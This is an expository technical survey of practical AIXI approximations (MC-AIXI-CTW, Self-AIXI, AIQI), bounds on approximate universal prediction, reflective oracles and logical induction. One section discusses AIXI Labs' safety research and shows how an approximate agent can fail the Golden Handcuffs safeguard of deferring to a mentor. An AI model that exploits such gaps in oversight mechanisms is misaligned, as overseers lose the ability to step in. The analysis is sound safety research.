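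The constant can be much smaller if we already have good programs. Suppose we know the best program for a deadline of 1 second, 2 seconds, 4 seconds and so on. We can run them one after another and use the latest result when the real deadline arrives. On a machine four times faster, this does at least as well as a program designed for that deadline. Rounding the deadline up to the next power of two at most doubles the time, and running the earlier programs first at most doubles it again.

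Finding good programs is the hard part, and the definition of bounded optimality doesn't count the work of finding them. *From Grind to Grasp* distinguishes the work of acquiring a capability from the work of using it. For example, a chess engine can look up a position in an endgame table that took a lot of work to build. Russell and Subramanian found bounded-optimal agents only for simple designs such as the mail sorter, and could not yet identify the best chess program for a computer with 8 megabytes.

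Someone also has to specify the environments and their probabilities, which is manageable for a mail sorter but not for an agent that must handle almost any environment. Using the mixture ξ would give every program on a given machine a well-defined but incomputable score, so we would again need a way to estimate it, such as AIXItl's proofs.

Russell and Subramanian believed, but did not claim to have proved, that designs that compute the ideal answer too slowly may be poor starting points for bounded-optimal ones. AIXItl fits this view because its construction doesn't show how to avoid running all 2^l programs. Chess is a counterexample because practical chess programs kept Shannon's game tree.

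## MC-AIXI-CTW and later versions of AIXI that run

AIXItl always finishes its calculations, but no real computer could run it. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes an agent, usually called MC-AIXI-CTW, that chooses each action within seconds on a workstation. It keeps the outline of AIXI's formula but replaces the two parts that make it impossible to run. Context tree weighting (CTW), a 1995 method for predicting binary sequences, replaces the mixture over all programs. Monte Carlo tree search, which had already done well in computer Go, replaces the exhaustive search through possible futures.

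### A mixture of suffix trees

CTW predicts the next bit from the most recent ones, and its hypotheses are suffix trees. To use a suffix tree, we start at the root, follow the branch for the latest bit, then the branch for the bit before it, and so on until we reach a leaf. The leaf estimates the chance that the next bit is a 1. If a zeros and b ones have followed this context so far, the estimate is

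(b + 1/2)/(a + b + 1).

If we limit the depth to one, there are only two trees. One is a single leaf, which ignores the past. The other has two leaves, one for each value of the last bit. CTW gives each tree a weight of 1/2. Suppose the data start with a 0, which serves only as context, and continue with 1010.

| Tree | Probability of 1010 | Weight afterwards | Chance that the next bit is a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
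| One leaf | 1/2 · 1/4 · 1/2 · 3/8 = 3/128 | 1/7 | 1/2 |
| Two leaves | 1/2 · 1/2 · 3/4 · 3/4 = 9/64 | 6/7 | 5/6 |
| Mixture of both | 21/256 | | 11/14 |

For deeper trees, CTW applies the same averaging at every node above the maximum depth:

P(node) = 1/2 · (probability if the node is a leaf) + 1/2 · P(child 0) · P(child 1).

If we multiply this out from the root, we get one term for every possible tree. There are 458,330 trees of depth five or less, but each new bit affects only the six nodes on one path, so CTW computes the whole mixture exactly in time proportional to the depth for each bit. Smaller trees get more weight because a tree's weight is 2^(−length), where the length is that of a simple code for its shape.

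To use CTW in an agent, Veness and colleagues encode the whole history as bits. They use the agent's actions as context but don't predict them, and they run a separate copy of CTW for each bit of the percept.

### Sampling the future

One of their test tasks is a 4 × 4 grid with four actions and two possible percepts. To look twelve steps ahead, expectimax would have to consider 8¹² futures, or about 69 billion. Monte Carlo tree search samples a few hundred and stores them in a growing tree. Each simulation works as follows:

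1. Start from the present history. Choose an action by the rule below, draw a percept at random from CTW's prediction, and update CTW as if the agent had really received that percept. Repeat until the simulation leaves the stored tree.
2. Add the new history to the tree.
3. Choose random actions up to the horizon, still drawing the percepts from CTW.
4. Add up the rewards and update the average at every node on the path.

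Inside the tree, the rule picks the action a with the highest value of

(average total reward after a, scaled to between 0 and 1) + C · √(ln T / Tₐ),

where T counts the earlier visits to this history and Tₐ counts those that continued with a. For example, let C be 1, and suppose 90 of 100 simulations tried one action and averaged 0.6, while 10 tried another and averaged 0.5. The scores are about 0.83 and 1.18, so the next simulation tries the second action. As the number of simulations grows, the averages converge to the expectimax values for the CTW mixture.

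Because CTW learns from the simulated percepts, the planner can account for the value of gathering information, as AIXI does. But in the experiments the planner searched only 2 to 12 steps ahead, and the benefits of information often come later. Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent act at random much of the time while it was learning.

### Scores on small games

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small tasks and a version of Pac-Man, without telling it the rules. After a learning period, they turned off random exploration and averaged the reward over 5,000 cycles. The table gives the experience and search the agent needed for near-optimal scores on five of the tasks. The last column shows the score with a simpler planner, which tries each first action, continues at random, and never builds a tree.

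| Task | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Time per action | Average reward | With the simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |

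In Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, the opponent played an unexploitable strategy, against which no player can average more than 1/18 (about 0.056) per round. The tic-tac-toe opponent moved at random. A win gave a reward of 2, so a player who always wins in three or four moves would average between 0.5 and 0.67 per move.

In Tiger, one door hides a tiger and another hides gold. The agent can listen for the tiger with 85% accuracy, which lowers its reward by 1. In Extended Tiger, listening helps only while the agent is sitting, and it must stand up before it can open a door. The simpler planner did hardly better there than an agent that listens forever. But on six of the eight tasks, it scored within 0.03 of the tree search. Veness and colleagues think an accurate model matters more on these modest tasks than planning several steps ahead.

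The Pac-Man task was much larger, with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent didn't know the layout of the maze and received only 16 bits of observation at a time. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Its predictions used only the last 96 bits of history, which is less than four cycles at 26 bits per cycle.

The agent matched or beat two other general-purpose learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every task where Veness and colleagues compared them. The results were encouraging for 2009 and 2010, but the tasks were tiny by today's standards. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound.

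### What remains of AIXI

Like AIXI, MC-AIXI-CTW predicts with a Bayesian mixture that favours simple hypotheses, and it chooses actions by their expected total reward under that mixture. But its mixture doesn't cover all programs. For example, Solomonoff induction learns the sequence 01001000100001..., in which each run of 0s is one longer than the last, because a short program prints it. A suffix tree of depth 96 can't predict the sequence once the runs are longer than 96 digits, because the previous 96 digits can then be all 0s whether the next digit is a 0 or a 1.

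With more simulations and deeper trees, MC-AIXI-CTW approaches the best policy for a mixture of suffix trees. It still isn't universal, because every suffix tree has a finite memory. The anytime algorithm for AIXI, by contrast, converges to near-optimal actions under the universal mixture.

Within this smaller class, the agent's total squared prediction error grows only logarithmically with time if the percepts depend only on a fixed number of recent cycles. Veness and colleagues argue that if the agent can also recover from any mistake, its average reward should approach the optimum over a long enough life, but they admit that this argument isn't completely rigorous.

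### Self-AIXI: predicting one's own actions

Later designs tried to remove the computationally intensive search. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, learns a mixture over its own possible policies as well as a mixture over environments. It estimates each action's value by assuming that it will behave afterwards as its self-model predicts, and takes the action with the highest estimate. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* suggests that human planning is similar, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

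For example, suppose a task has two moves. Starting left always gives a reward of 0.6, while starting right gives 1 if the second move is also right and 0 otherwise. An agent that expects to make its second move at random values starting right at 0.5, so it goes left. If it ever starts right, it will see that moving right again gives 1, and do so. Once its self-model assigns this second move a probability of 0.9, the agent values starting right at 0.9 and has found the best plan without searching ahead.

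But an agent that always goes left never gets this experience. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI only under extra assumptions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that one of them is a grain of truth, which requires the self-model to include the policy that Self-AIXI actually follows. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, keep this assumption but replace the less justified ones with a small rate of random exploration. They prove that this version eventually stays within a chosen margin of the best achievable value.

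### AIQI: predicting rewards directly

Kim and Lee's own agent, Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), does without a model of the environment too. It treats its future reward as something to predict from the history, like the next digit of a sequence:

1. Define the return of a step as the discounted reward over the next H steps, rounded down to one of M levels.
2. Insert past returns into the history, so that a Bayesian predictor can learn what return tends to follow which action.
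3. For each available action, predict the return and calculate its average.
4. Take the action with the highest average, except for a small probability τ of acting at random.

The agent learns a step's return only after H steps, so it can't insert the most recent returns. It therefore inserts one return every N steps, where N is at least H, and rotates through N predictors. For example, with H = N = 4, the predictor for step 13 uses the returns of steps 1, 5 and 9. The agent already knows the return of step 9 because it covers the rewards of steps 9 to 12.

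Kim and Lee prove that for any margin ε, with suitable settings, AIQI's value eventually comes within ε of the best achievable value and stays there, with probability 1. They cite a 2011 proof that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, meets this standard when ε is below 1/4. As with BayesExp, an agent that has already entered a trap can still meet the standard.

The theorem has its own grain-of-truth requirement, that the predictor's hypotheses include the true distribution of returns under AIQI's behaviour, which itself depends on the predictor. Kim and Lee meet this with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that can predict programs that consult it. The settings are also demanding. If each reward counts 1% less than the one before and ε is 0.1, the theorem requires 10,000 levels of return, a horizon of 917 steps, about 1,300 predictors and random actions at most once in 10,000 steps.

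AIQI's lack of an environment model can be a disadvantage when it learns from someone else's behaviour. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for ten correct moves in a row, 0 for starting correctly and then making a mistake, and 0.2 for starting any other way. If the demonstrator starts correctly but finishes only one time in ten, AIQI learns to expect an average reward of 0.1 from a correct start and avoids it. An agent with an environment model can work out that it could do better than the demonstrator. Kim and Lee use a similar construction to prove that AIQI lacks one of AIXI's guarantees.

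In their experiments, they used CTW to predict the returns and compared the resulting agent, AIQI-CTW, with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, with eight runs of each. AIQI-CTW earned more reward for the same computing time on all three. The comparison favours it somewhat, because they cut MC-AIXI-CTW's lifetime to 10,000 cycles and its search on the grid to 40 simulations, where Veness and colleagues had used 500. They acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. AIQI-CTW's settings were also far from those in the theorem, with nine levels of return and a horizon of four steps in rock-paper-scissors.

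In *Even better Open-source AIT Software*, Noah (2026) announced a new version of Infotheory, a free library that includes both MC-AIXI-CTW and AIQI-CTW. Its MC-AIXI-CTW runs 70 to 140 times as fast as the Python program that Kim and Lee adapted, and its AIQI-CTW is still 5 to 10 times as fast as its MC-AIXI-CTW. The faster code didn't change how well MC-AIXI-CTW played. In 18 trials comparing it with two older implementations, it scored below both in six, above both in five and between them in seven. Users can also replace CTW with other predictors, including a small language model.

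### Planning with an approximate predictor

If we replace CTW with a neural network trained to imitate the universal mixture, its predictions will still have some error. Li and Teng bound how large that error can be on a rare source when the predictor only observes. An agent faces a further problem because its actions determine which predictions it needs.

Suwandi (2026) gives a simple example in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*. An agent makes 20 binary choices and then receives a reward of 0 or 1. The probability of a reward of 1 is 1/4 if the agent chooses 0 every time, and 1/2 for every other sequence of choices. The learned model is correct except for the sequence of twenty 0s, where it predicts a probability of 3/4. If the training data came from random choices, this sequence appeared about once in a million episodes, so the model's average gap from the truth is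 less than a millionth of a bit. But a planner that uses the model will pick that sequence, and its expected reward will be 1/4 lower than with any other.

Suwandi measures this problem with a coverage ratio κ for each policy. It is the largest factor by which the policy is more likely than the training policy to reach any particular history and action. In the example, κ is 2²⁰ for the series of 0s. Let η be the gap in bits between the ideal mixture and the learned model on the training distribution, and scale the total reward to between 0 and 1. Let the planning error ζ be the amount by which the chosen policy falls short of the best one according to the learned model. Under the ideal mixture, the chosen policy then loses at most

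ζ + √(η · ln 2 / 2) · (√κ₁ + √κ₂),

where κ₁ is the ratio for the best policy under the ideal mixture and κ₂ is the ratio for the chosen one. If both are 100 and η is 0.001, the bound is 0.37 plus the planning error. Reducing η to 0.00001 lowers 0.37 to 0.037.

The training policy must also cover the better policy's actions. If it always took the safe action, the learned model may be completely wrong about a better action, and the planner will never try it. An infinite ratio makes the bound useless, so Suwandi also proves a version that adds the probability of entering a poorly covered branch and uses a smaller ratio for the other branches.

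Prediction errors from rare environments and rare actions can multiply. Suwandi proves that for infinitely many computable environments, some predictor within the allowed gap has an extra prediction error of order κ · η · 2^K, where K is the length of the shortest program for the environment. With K = 20, η = 0.001 and κ = 100, that is about 100,000, compared with about 1,000 for a passive predictor. The factors κ and 2^K multiply when the agent has identified the environment before it makes the affected predictions. If all environments look the same until then, the factor 2^K disappears.

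MC-AIXI-CTW's random exploration gives poor coverage in this sense, because any particular series of twelve moves on the 4 × 4 grid comes up about once in 17 million attempts. The agent can still predict what follows because CTW pools all histories with the same recent bits. Suwandi's ratios concern whole histories, so the bounds don't justify this pooling, which is safe only if the older bits don't matter. The bounds also don't apply to AIXI itself, because they assume a finite horizon and probabilities that sum to one. Nobody has verified the required gap for a trained network.

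### Evidence for the ideal or for the substitutions?

Veness and colleagues concluded that AIXI's theory can guide the design of practical algorithms. They used it to decide how to combine a predictor that takes actions as input with a planner that keeps updating the predictor as it looks ahead. But CTW and Monte Carlo tree search had both worked well before anyone combined them in this way, so much of the agent's success must be due to them. The results suggest that CTW mattered most, since replacing the tree search with a much simpler planner usually made little difference, and AIQI-CTW, which doesn't search at all, does better with the same computing time.

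The experiments also couldn't test the distinctive claim about AIXI, that it does well across a very broad range of tasks. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues note that a specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of tasks, and that AIXI's advantage is certain only as the set becomes very broad. Most of the eight small tasks suit a predictor with a short memory, and Veness and colleagues chose the context depth and planning horizon separately for each. A better test would widen the class of hypotheses step by step, keep the other settings fixed, and measure the score on tasks nobody had chosen in advance. Success on that test would be evidence for the ideal, whereas the results so far show only that its structure is compatible with a working agent.

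Genewein and colleagues are similarly cautious. They write that modern AI developments are arguably "not mainly driven by Universal AI theory", and compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't provide a recipe for an engine. But they think Self-AIXI and AIQI show that a good enough predictor could do most of what AIXI does. If training on vast amounts of data produces increasingly universal predictors, adding planning to a language model would follow AIXI's basic design. They regard this as partial and inconclusive support for the current approach to AI. They leave open whether language models trained with rewards already plan implicitly.

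### AIXI Labs and the transfer of safety arguments

AIXI Labs, an AI safety organisation founded in 2026, plans to prove which risks and safeguards apply to variants of AIXI, then adapt the most promising safeguards to agents built on language models and test them. It also hopes to make a more rigorous scientific case that superintelligent AI could be catastrophic. The group doesn't intend to train language models to be more like AIXI, and expects to argue against doing so. Yegon Kim, one of AIQI's inventors, is a research fellow there.

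The plan relies on the belief that agents which keep learning and pursue long-term rewards come to resemble some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful. AIXI Labs concedes that this belief needs a more rigorous basis, and that it doesn't know how close the resemblance will be. Critics object that AIXI takes its reward as given, whereas developers use rewards to produce the behaviour they want. Developers now mostly train models on text and then reward them over short episodes, where the reward is easier to judge and protect. Results about an agent that maximises reward over its whole life may not apply to these models.

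An approximation can lose a safety guarantee even if it closely resembles the ideal agent. Suwandi examines Golden Handcuffs, a 2026 proposal by Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen for an AIXI-like agent that hands control to a mentor when its expected reward falls below a threshold. An approximate agent is certain to make the same decision as the ideal agent about handing over control only if the ideal agent's expected reward is far enough from that threshold. How far depends on coverage, prediction error and planning error.

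The two agents can also agree on whether to call the mentor and still act differently. Suppose two environments are equally likely and each rewards a different action. The ideal agent is indifferent, and its tie-breaking rule picks the first action, while a tiny prediction error makes the approximate agent pick the second. Neither calls the mentor, since both expect a good reward. In the environment that rewards the first action, the ideal agent always succeeds and its approximation always fails.

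## Reflective oracles and logical induction: assumed abilities that were later specified

AIXI treats everything outside itself as an environment that it can learn to predict. That environment may include other agents that are trying to predict AIXI. Game theory usually assumes that players hold correct beliefs about one another, and standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Neither theory explains how a reasoner could acquire these abilities. In 2015 and 2016, researchers at MIRI and their colleagues gave a precise account of each ability.

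### Why AIXI cannot predict another AIXI

Suppose two AIXI agents play matching pennies, where each lays down a penny and agent 1 wins if the sides match, and agent 2 wins if they differ. To play well, each agent has to predict the other. But AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approach from below. An environment that contains a second AIXI has to produce that agent's actions, and Leike and Hutter showed that no program can compute them. The true environment is therefore missing from AIXI's hypotheses, so the guarantee that it will learn to predict no longer applies. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) calls this a "pretty fundamental flaw", because the real world contains equally powerful systems.

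Enlarging the class of hypotheses doesn't bring the agent into it. If the environments can use a halting oracle, an agent that averages over all of them needs a stronger oracle. Limiting computing time leads to the same problem, because a predictor that runs every program for T steps takes far more than T steps itself. Direct simulation also fails, because agent 1 would simulate agent 2, which would simulate agent 1, without end.

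Game theorists usually avoid this regress by assuming that the players are in a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. In matching pennies, both players then choose heads half the time. The assumption doesn't explain how the players come to expect this of each other. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave a partial explanation in 1993 for players who repeat a game forever and always respond optimally to their beliefs. If those beliefs give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium.

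This condition, called a grain of truth, is hard to meet. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting. The example starts with the class of all strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The best response to such an opponent is to cooperate until the opponent seems about to defect and then defect forever, which is also a strategy in the class. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may be to return to cooperation after a defection, which no strategy in the original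 class does.

For more than twenty years, only small classes like this one were known to work, and several theorems suggested that large ones were impossible.

### An oracle that may toss a coin

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, introduced the device that made a solution possible. A reflective oracle takes questions about machines that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. Each question names a machine T, an input x and a fraction p, and the oracle replies with 0 or 1:

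- If T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p, the reply is 1.
- If T outputs 0 on x with probability greater than 1 − p, the reply is 0.
- Otherwise the oracle may give either reply, or choose between them at random.

We can try to contradict this oracle with the diagonal argument from the halting problem. Suppose a machine queries the oracle on whether the machine itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability r, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

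If r is less than 1/2, the machine outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle must always reply 1, which makes r equal to 1. If r is greater than 1/2, the machine outputs 0 more than half the time, so the oracle must always reply 0, which makes r equal to 0. Both cases are contradictory, so r must be 1/2. The machine then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the case in which the oracle is allowed to reply randomly. If the machine asks about 0.7 instead, the oracle must reply 1 with probability 0.3, and the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.7.

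The oracle also has some freedom when a machine might never answer. For example, a machine T might output 1 with probability 0.3, output 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise run forever. The oracle must reply 1 for every p below 0.3 and 0 for every p above 0.5, but it may give either reply in between. Under a stricter version of the definition, the replies switch from 1 to 0 at a single threshold q between 0.3 and 0.5, inclusive. An agent can find q by binary search over p and then treat it as the probability of a 1. The oracle in effect divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, and in the same way it turns every semimeasure into a proper measure.

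Because of this freedom, a reflective oracle doesn't solve the halting problem. It may give the same answers about a machine that never halts as about a machine that outputs 1. Leike and colleagues prove that no machine can decide halting correctly whichever reflective oracle it is given.

### Why a reflective oracle exists, and how to approach one

The definition is circular because the right replies depend on how the machines behave, which depends on the replies. So we have to prove that some set of replies satisfies it. A guess at the probability of every reply determines how the machines would behave, and that behaviour determines which replies would be right. A reflective oracle is a guess that is among the right replies for the behaviour it produces.

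For the contrary machine, the right reply is 1 if the guess r is below 1/2 and 0 if it is above 1/2. If r is exactly 1/2, every probability from 0 to 1 is right, including 1/2. In the general case, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem shows that some guess is among its own right replies. The theorem applies when the guesses form a compact convex set and each guess has a non-empty, closed and convex set of right replies. It also requires that if a sequence of guesses and right replies converges, the limiting reply is right for the limiting guess. Replies must be allowed to be random, because the set containing only 0 and 1 is not convex. There are infinitely many questions, so the proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem, which Ky Fan published in 1952.

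This proof doesn't show how to find the oracle, and at first it seemed that the oracle might lie outside the arithmetical hierarchy altogether. Leike and colleagues then found a search procedure that converges on one:

1. List all possible questions. At level k, guess the reply probabilities for the first k questions, rounded to multiples of 2^(−k).
2. Run each machine in those questions for k steps, using the guessed replies and allowing for rounding errors. If a machine asks a question that isn't among the first k, stop it. This gives minimum values for its chances of outputting 0 and 1.
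3. If these minimum values already show that a guessed reply is wrong, reject the guess. Otherwise, refine it at level k + 1.
4. If every refinement fails, go back a level and try another guess.

Suppose the contrary machine needs ten steps to finish. The guess that the oracle always replies 1 to it can survive the first nine levels, but the search will reject it and all its refinements by level 10. Each level has only finitely many guesses, so the search can return to it only finitely often. Because a reflective oracle exists, some chain of guesses is never rejected. The replies therefore settle, though nobody can tell when the search has backtracked for the last time. This makes the oracle limit computable, at level Δ₂ of the hierarchy. If we limit the length of the questions and the machines' running time, only finitely many questions remain, and a program can find consistent replies and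 stop.

Some reflective oracles are not limit computable. An oracle's answers about machines that never halt are unconstrained, so they can encode any sequence, including ones that no program can compute in the limit.

### Bayesian agents that can predict one another

To solve the grain of truth problem, Leike and colleagues take the class of all environments that a machine with the oracle can generate, where the oracle fills in any missing probability. They show that both parts of a Bayesian agent belong to this class.

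The agent's beliefs are a weighted average over all environments in the class, much like AIXI's mixture. A machine with access to the oracle can approximate this average from below, and the oracle completes it into a proper measure. The completed average is therefore also an environment in the class.

The agent must also choose the best action, and ties made this difficult for AIXI. Here the oracle settles them. For actions α and β, the agent builds a machine that outputs 1 with probability

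(V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2,

where V is the value of an action, and asks whether this is greater than 1/2. If α is worth 0.7 and β is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the reply is 1 and the agent takes α. If the two actions are worth the same, the probability is exactly 1/2. The oracle may then reply either way, and either action is optimal. With a limit-computable oracle, exactly optimal policies are therefore limit computable too.

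An environment made up of a computable game and several such agents belongs to the class, so every agent's prior contains a grain of truth. If the agents know the game and each other's programs, their optimal policies form a Nash equilibrium. In a single round of matching pennies, for example, both agents must choose heads 50% of the time. If the oracle's replies made agent 1 choose heads 60% of the time, agent 2 would always choose tails, and agent 1's best response would be to always choose tails too, which contradicts the 60%.

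In 2016, Leike and colleagues wrote that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem immediately applied to agents that have to learn about each other. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Cole Wyeth, Hutter, and Leike and Taylor themselves concluded that the earlier paper had not fully formulated or proved this result, and they supplied the proof. In any computable game that players repeat forever while seeing each other's moves, Bayesian players with the oracle eventually play much as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. They don't need to know each other's rewards. They also don't need to know that the others are Bayesian, which the 2016 paper had required.

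Bayesian agents can still fail if they don't know the game. Suppose agent 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, and agent 2 always plays heads. Agent 1 wins two of every three rounds, but could win them all by always playing heads. Agent 2 could win every round by playing the opposite of agent 1's pattern. But if both have suitable dogmatic priors, like the one that kept AIXI on the left lever, neither ever tries anything else.

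Thompson sampling avoids this. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. If all the agents do this, the probability that each agent is within ε of its best response tends to 1 in any computable game. The agents do not need to know at the start that other agents exist. As with BayesExp, the extra exploration can be dangerous.

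### How the result escapes the impossibility theorems

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that in many games, no class of strategies can meet four conditions at once. One of them, purity, roughly requires that for every random strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only takes actions the random one takes with at least some minimum probability. The oracle's class fails this condition because it contains a random strategy that, at step t, consults the oracle about the tth machine on a list and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so at some step it takes an action that this random strategy never takes.

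Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) argued that if you change every reward in matching pennies by a tiny random amount, two actions will almost never have exactly the same value, so rational players won't randomise. Such players either fail to predict each other or miss the chance to exploit a predictable opponent. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class of games is countable, so it doesn't allow changes by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also influences the agents' beliefs through its choices about machines that never halt, and it can make the values of two actions exactly equal.

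The reply is correct, but its explanation of why players randomise is odd. They randomise because the oracle has adjusted their beliefs until they are perfectly indifferent, which is not a plausible account of how people play matching pennies.

### The reflective universal inductor

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* objects to the way reflective oracles fill in missing probability. A machine that never halts outputs no next bit, but the oracle may still assign its probability to 0 or 1, in a way unrelated to how simple the machine is. The paper therefore proposes a different oracle, which answers questions about a single universal mixture ρ. Given a history h, a bit b and a fraction p, the oracle returns 1 if ρ(b | h) is greater than p and 0 if it is less. If they are equal, it may answer at random. The mixture ρ averages over machines that can consult this same oracle, so the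 definition is again circular. The paper proves that such an oracle exists and calls the resulting predictor a reflective universal inductor. It is unclear whether each prior has only one such inductor.

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the questions | Any machine that uses the oracle | One mixture over all permitted machines |
| Probability lost when a machine never answers | The oracle assigns it to 0 or 1 | It stays out of the mixture |
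| Agents' priors | May differ | Must be the same |
| Questions a machine may ask | No limit | It must fix a limit before each output bit |
| Planning | Over an infinite future | A limited number of steps ahead |

Because the number of questions is limited, the agents in the paper can't always compare two actions exactly, which can take infinitely many questions. They therefore plan k steps ahead with a small error, and over time k grows and the error shrinks. They have a grain of truth, and when they interact, each one's behaviour converges to a near-best response to its own beliefs. But for any fixed k, the paper constructs a universal machine and an environment for which the agent never converges to its best response, despite the grain of truth. This refutes a conjecture about the conditions under which Self-AIXI converges to AIXI.

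### Everyone must use the same oracle

Both kinds of oracle solve the problem only if all the agents consult the same one, which is a strong assumption. Suppose two drivers must each choose the left or right side of the road, and are safe only if they choose the same side. Each driver's program asks the oracle whether the other driver's program chooses left with probability greater than 1/2, and follows the reply. The oracle's replies can be consistent in three ways: both drivers always keep left, both always keep right, or both toss a coin.

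Wyeth and colleagues prove that if the machines in a group ask only about each other, any consistent set of replies about them can be extended to a complete reflective oracle. So there is a reflective oracle for each of the three outcomes. If one driver consults a keep-left oracle and the other a keep-right oracle, they crash, even though both oracles satisfy the definition. The definition doesn't determine which side of the road to use. That depends on the choice of oracle, which the drivers must somehow share in advance.

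A driver with a keep-left oracle could learn from experience that the other driver keeps right, because "always keep right" is a computable strategy and every reflective oracle's class contains all computable strategies. Such learning is not guaranteed for strategies that depend on the other oracle in more complicated ways.

Wyeth and colleagues admit that assuming a common oracle is hard to justify. They suggest that the assumption may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. It is also natural for an agent that predicts only itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls the shared oracle a form of "precomputed consistency" and leaves removing it to future work. The paper compares the oracle to a neural network trained on data from interacting agents. The network avoids an endless regress because it returns a prediction without simulating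 any agent. But a practical approximation will probably not have a grain of truth, and nobody knows how quickly the benefits disappear without one.

### Logical omniscience

Agents with a reflective oracle still have unlimited time to think. A real reasoner is often uncertain about facts it could work out if it had more time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes how such a reasoner can assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

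In a talk on this work, Garrabrant and colleagues contrast a ten-sided die with the tenth digit of √10. Without new evidence, the probability that the die shows a 7 stays at 10% however long we think about it. The probability that the digit is a 7 might reasonably be 10% after a minute's thought, 1% after a day and 0% after unlimited time. Probability theory doesn't allow this change, because it requires a reasoner to assign probability 1 to everything that follows logically from its beliefs and 0 to everything they rule out, so the reasoner must know the digit from the start. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

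No program can meet this requirement for statements of arithmetic, because another program could look up the probability assigned to its own output being 1 and then do the opposite of what that probability predicts. We could use a halting oracle to find out which statements have proofs, but not what to believe about the digit after one minute. Probability theory leaves this open too, so assuming "a reasonable probability, given the time available" meant assuming an oracle that nobody had specified. Someone had to define what makes such a probability reasonable before anyone could approximate it.

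### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Logical induction defines reasonable probabilities by treating them as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. On day n, the reasoner offers to buy or sell shares in any statement at a price Pₙ between $0 and $1. Meanwhile, a deductive process, such as a program that lists theorems, proves more and more statements.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) summarises the definition of logical induction. A trader is a strategy that decides each day which shares to buy and sell, and its trades must vary continuously with the prices. We value its holdings in every way that is logically consistent with the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the market if, over time, these values are bounded below but not above. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader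 exploits the market. A trader is efficiently computable if its decisions for day n can be computed in time polynomial in n.

The lower limit rules out reckless strategies, such as doubling the stake after every loss, that risk unlimited debt in order to win.

Suppose that on each day n, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" is $0.20, although 7s appear to occur randomly and make up only a tenth of the digits. A trader can sell a share, wait until the deductive process has established that digit, and then sell a share in a later digit. It makes $0.10 per sale on average, so its profit grows without limit, while its possible losses are limited. No trader can do this in a market that meets the criterion, so the market's prices must approach $0.10 unless some efficient method can predict the digits better.

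### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the criterion. On day n, it does the following:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all efficient traders.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any trade that could lose more than the copy's budget.
3. It combines the copies into one fund, where the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars has weight 2^(−k−b).
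4. It searches for prices at which the fund's trades that day can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true.

The fund can gain at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 dollar. If some trader could exploit the market, its losses would have a limit, so the algorithm would never scale down a copy with a large enough budget, and that copy's profit would grow without limit. The other copies together can lose at most $2 because of their small weights, so the fund's profit would also grow without limit, which contradicts the $1 maximum.

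Step 4 always succeeds, for a reason similar to the one that makes reflective oracles possible. Suppose the fund buys shares in a statement when the price is below $0.60 and sells when it is above. At exactly $0.60 it doesn't trade, so it can't gain anything. If the fund would buy at every price, the algorithm sets the price to $1, where the shares can't make a profit. A fixed-point theorem guarantees suitable prices for all statements at once, as long as the fund's trades change continuously with the prices. Because a small gain is allowed, rounded prices are good enough, and the algorithm can try finer and finer grids until it finds some that work.

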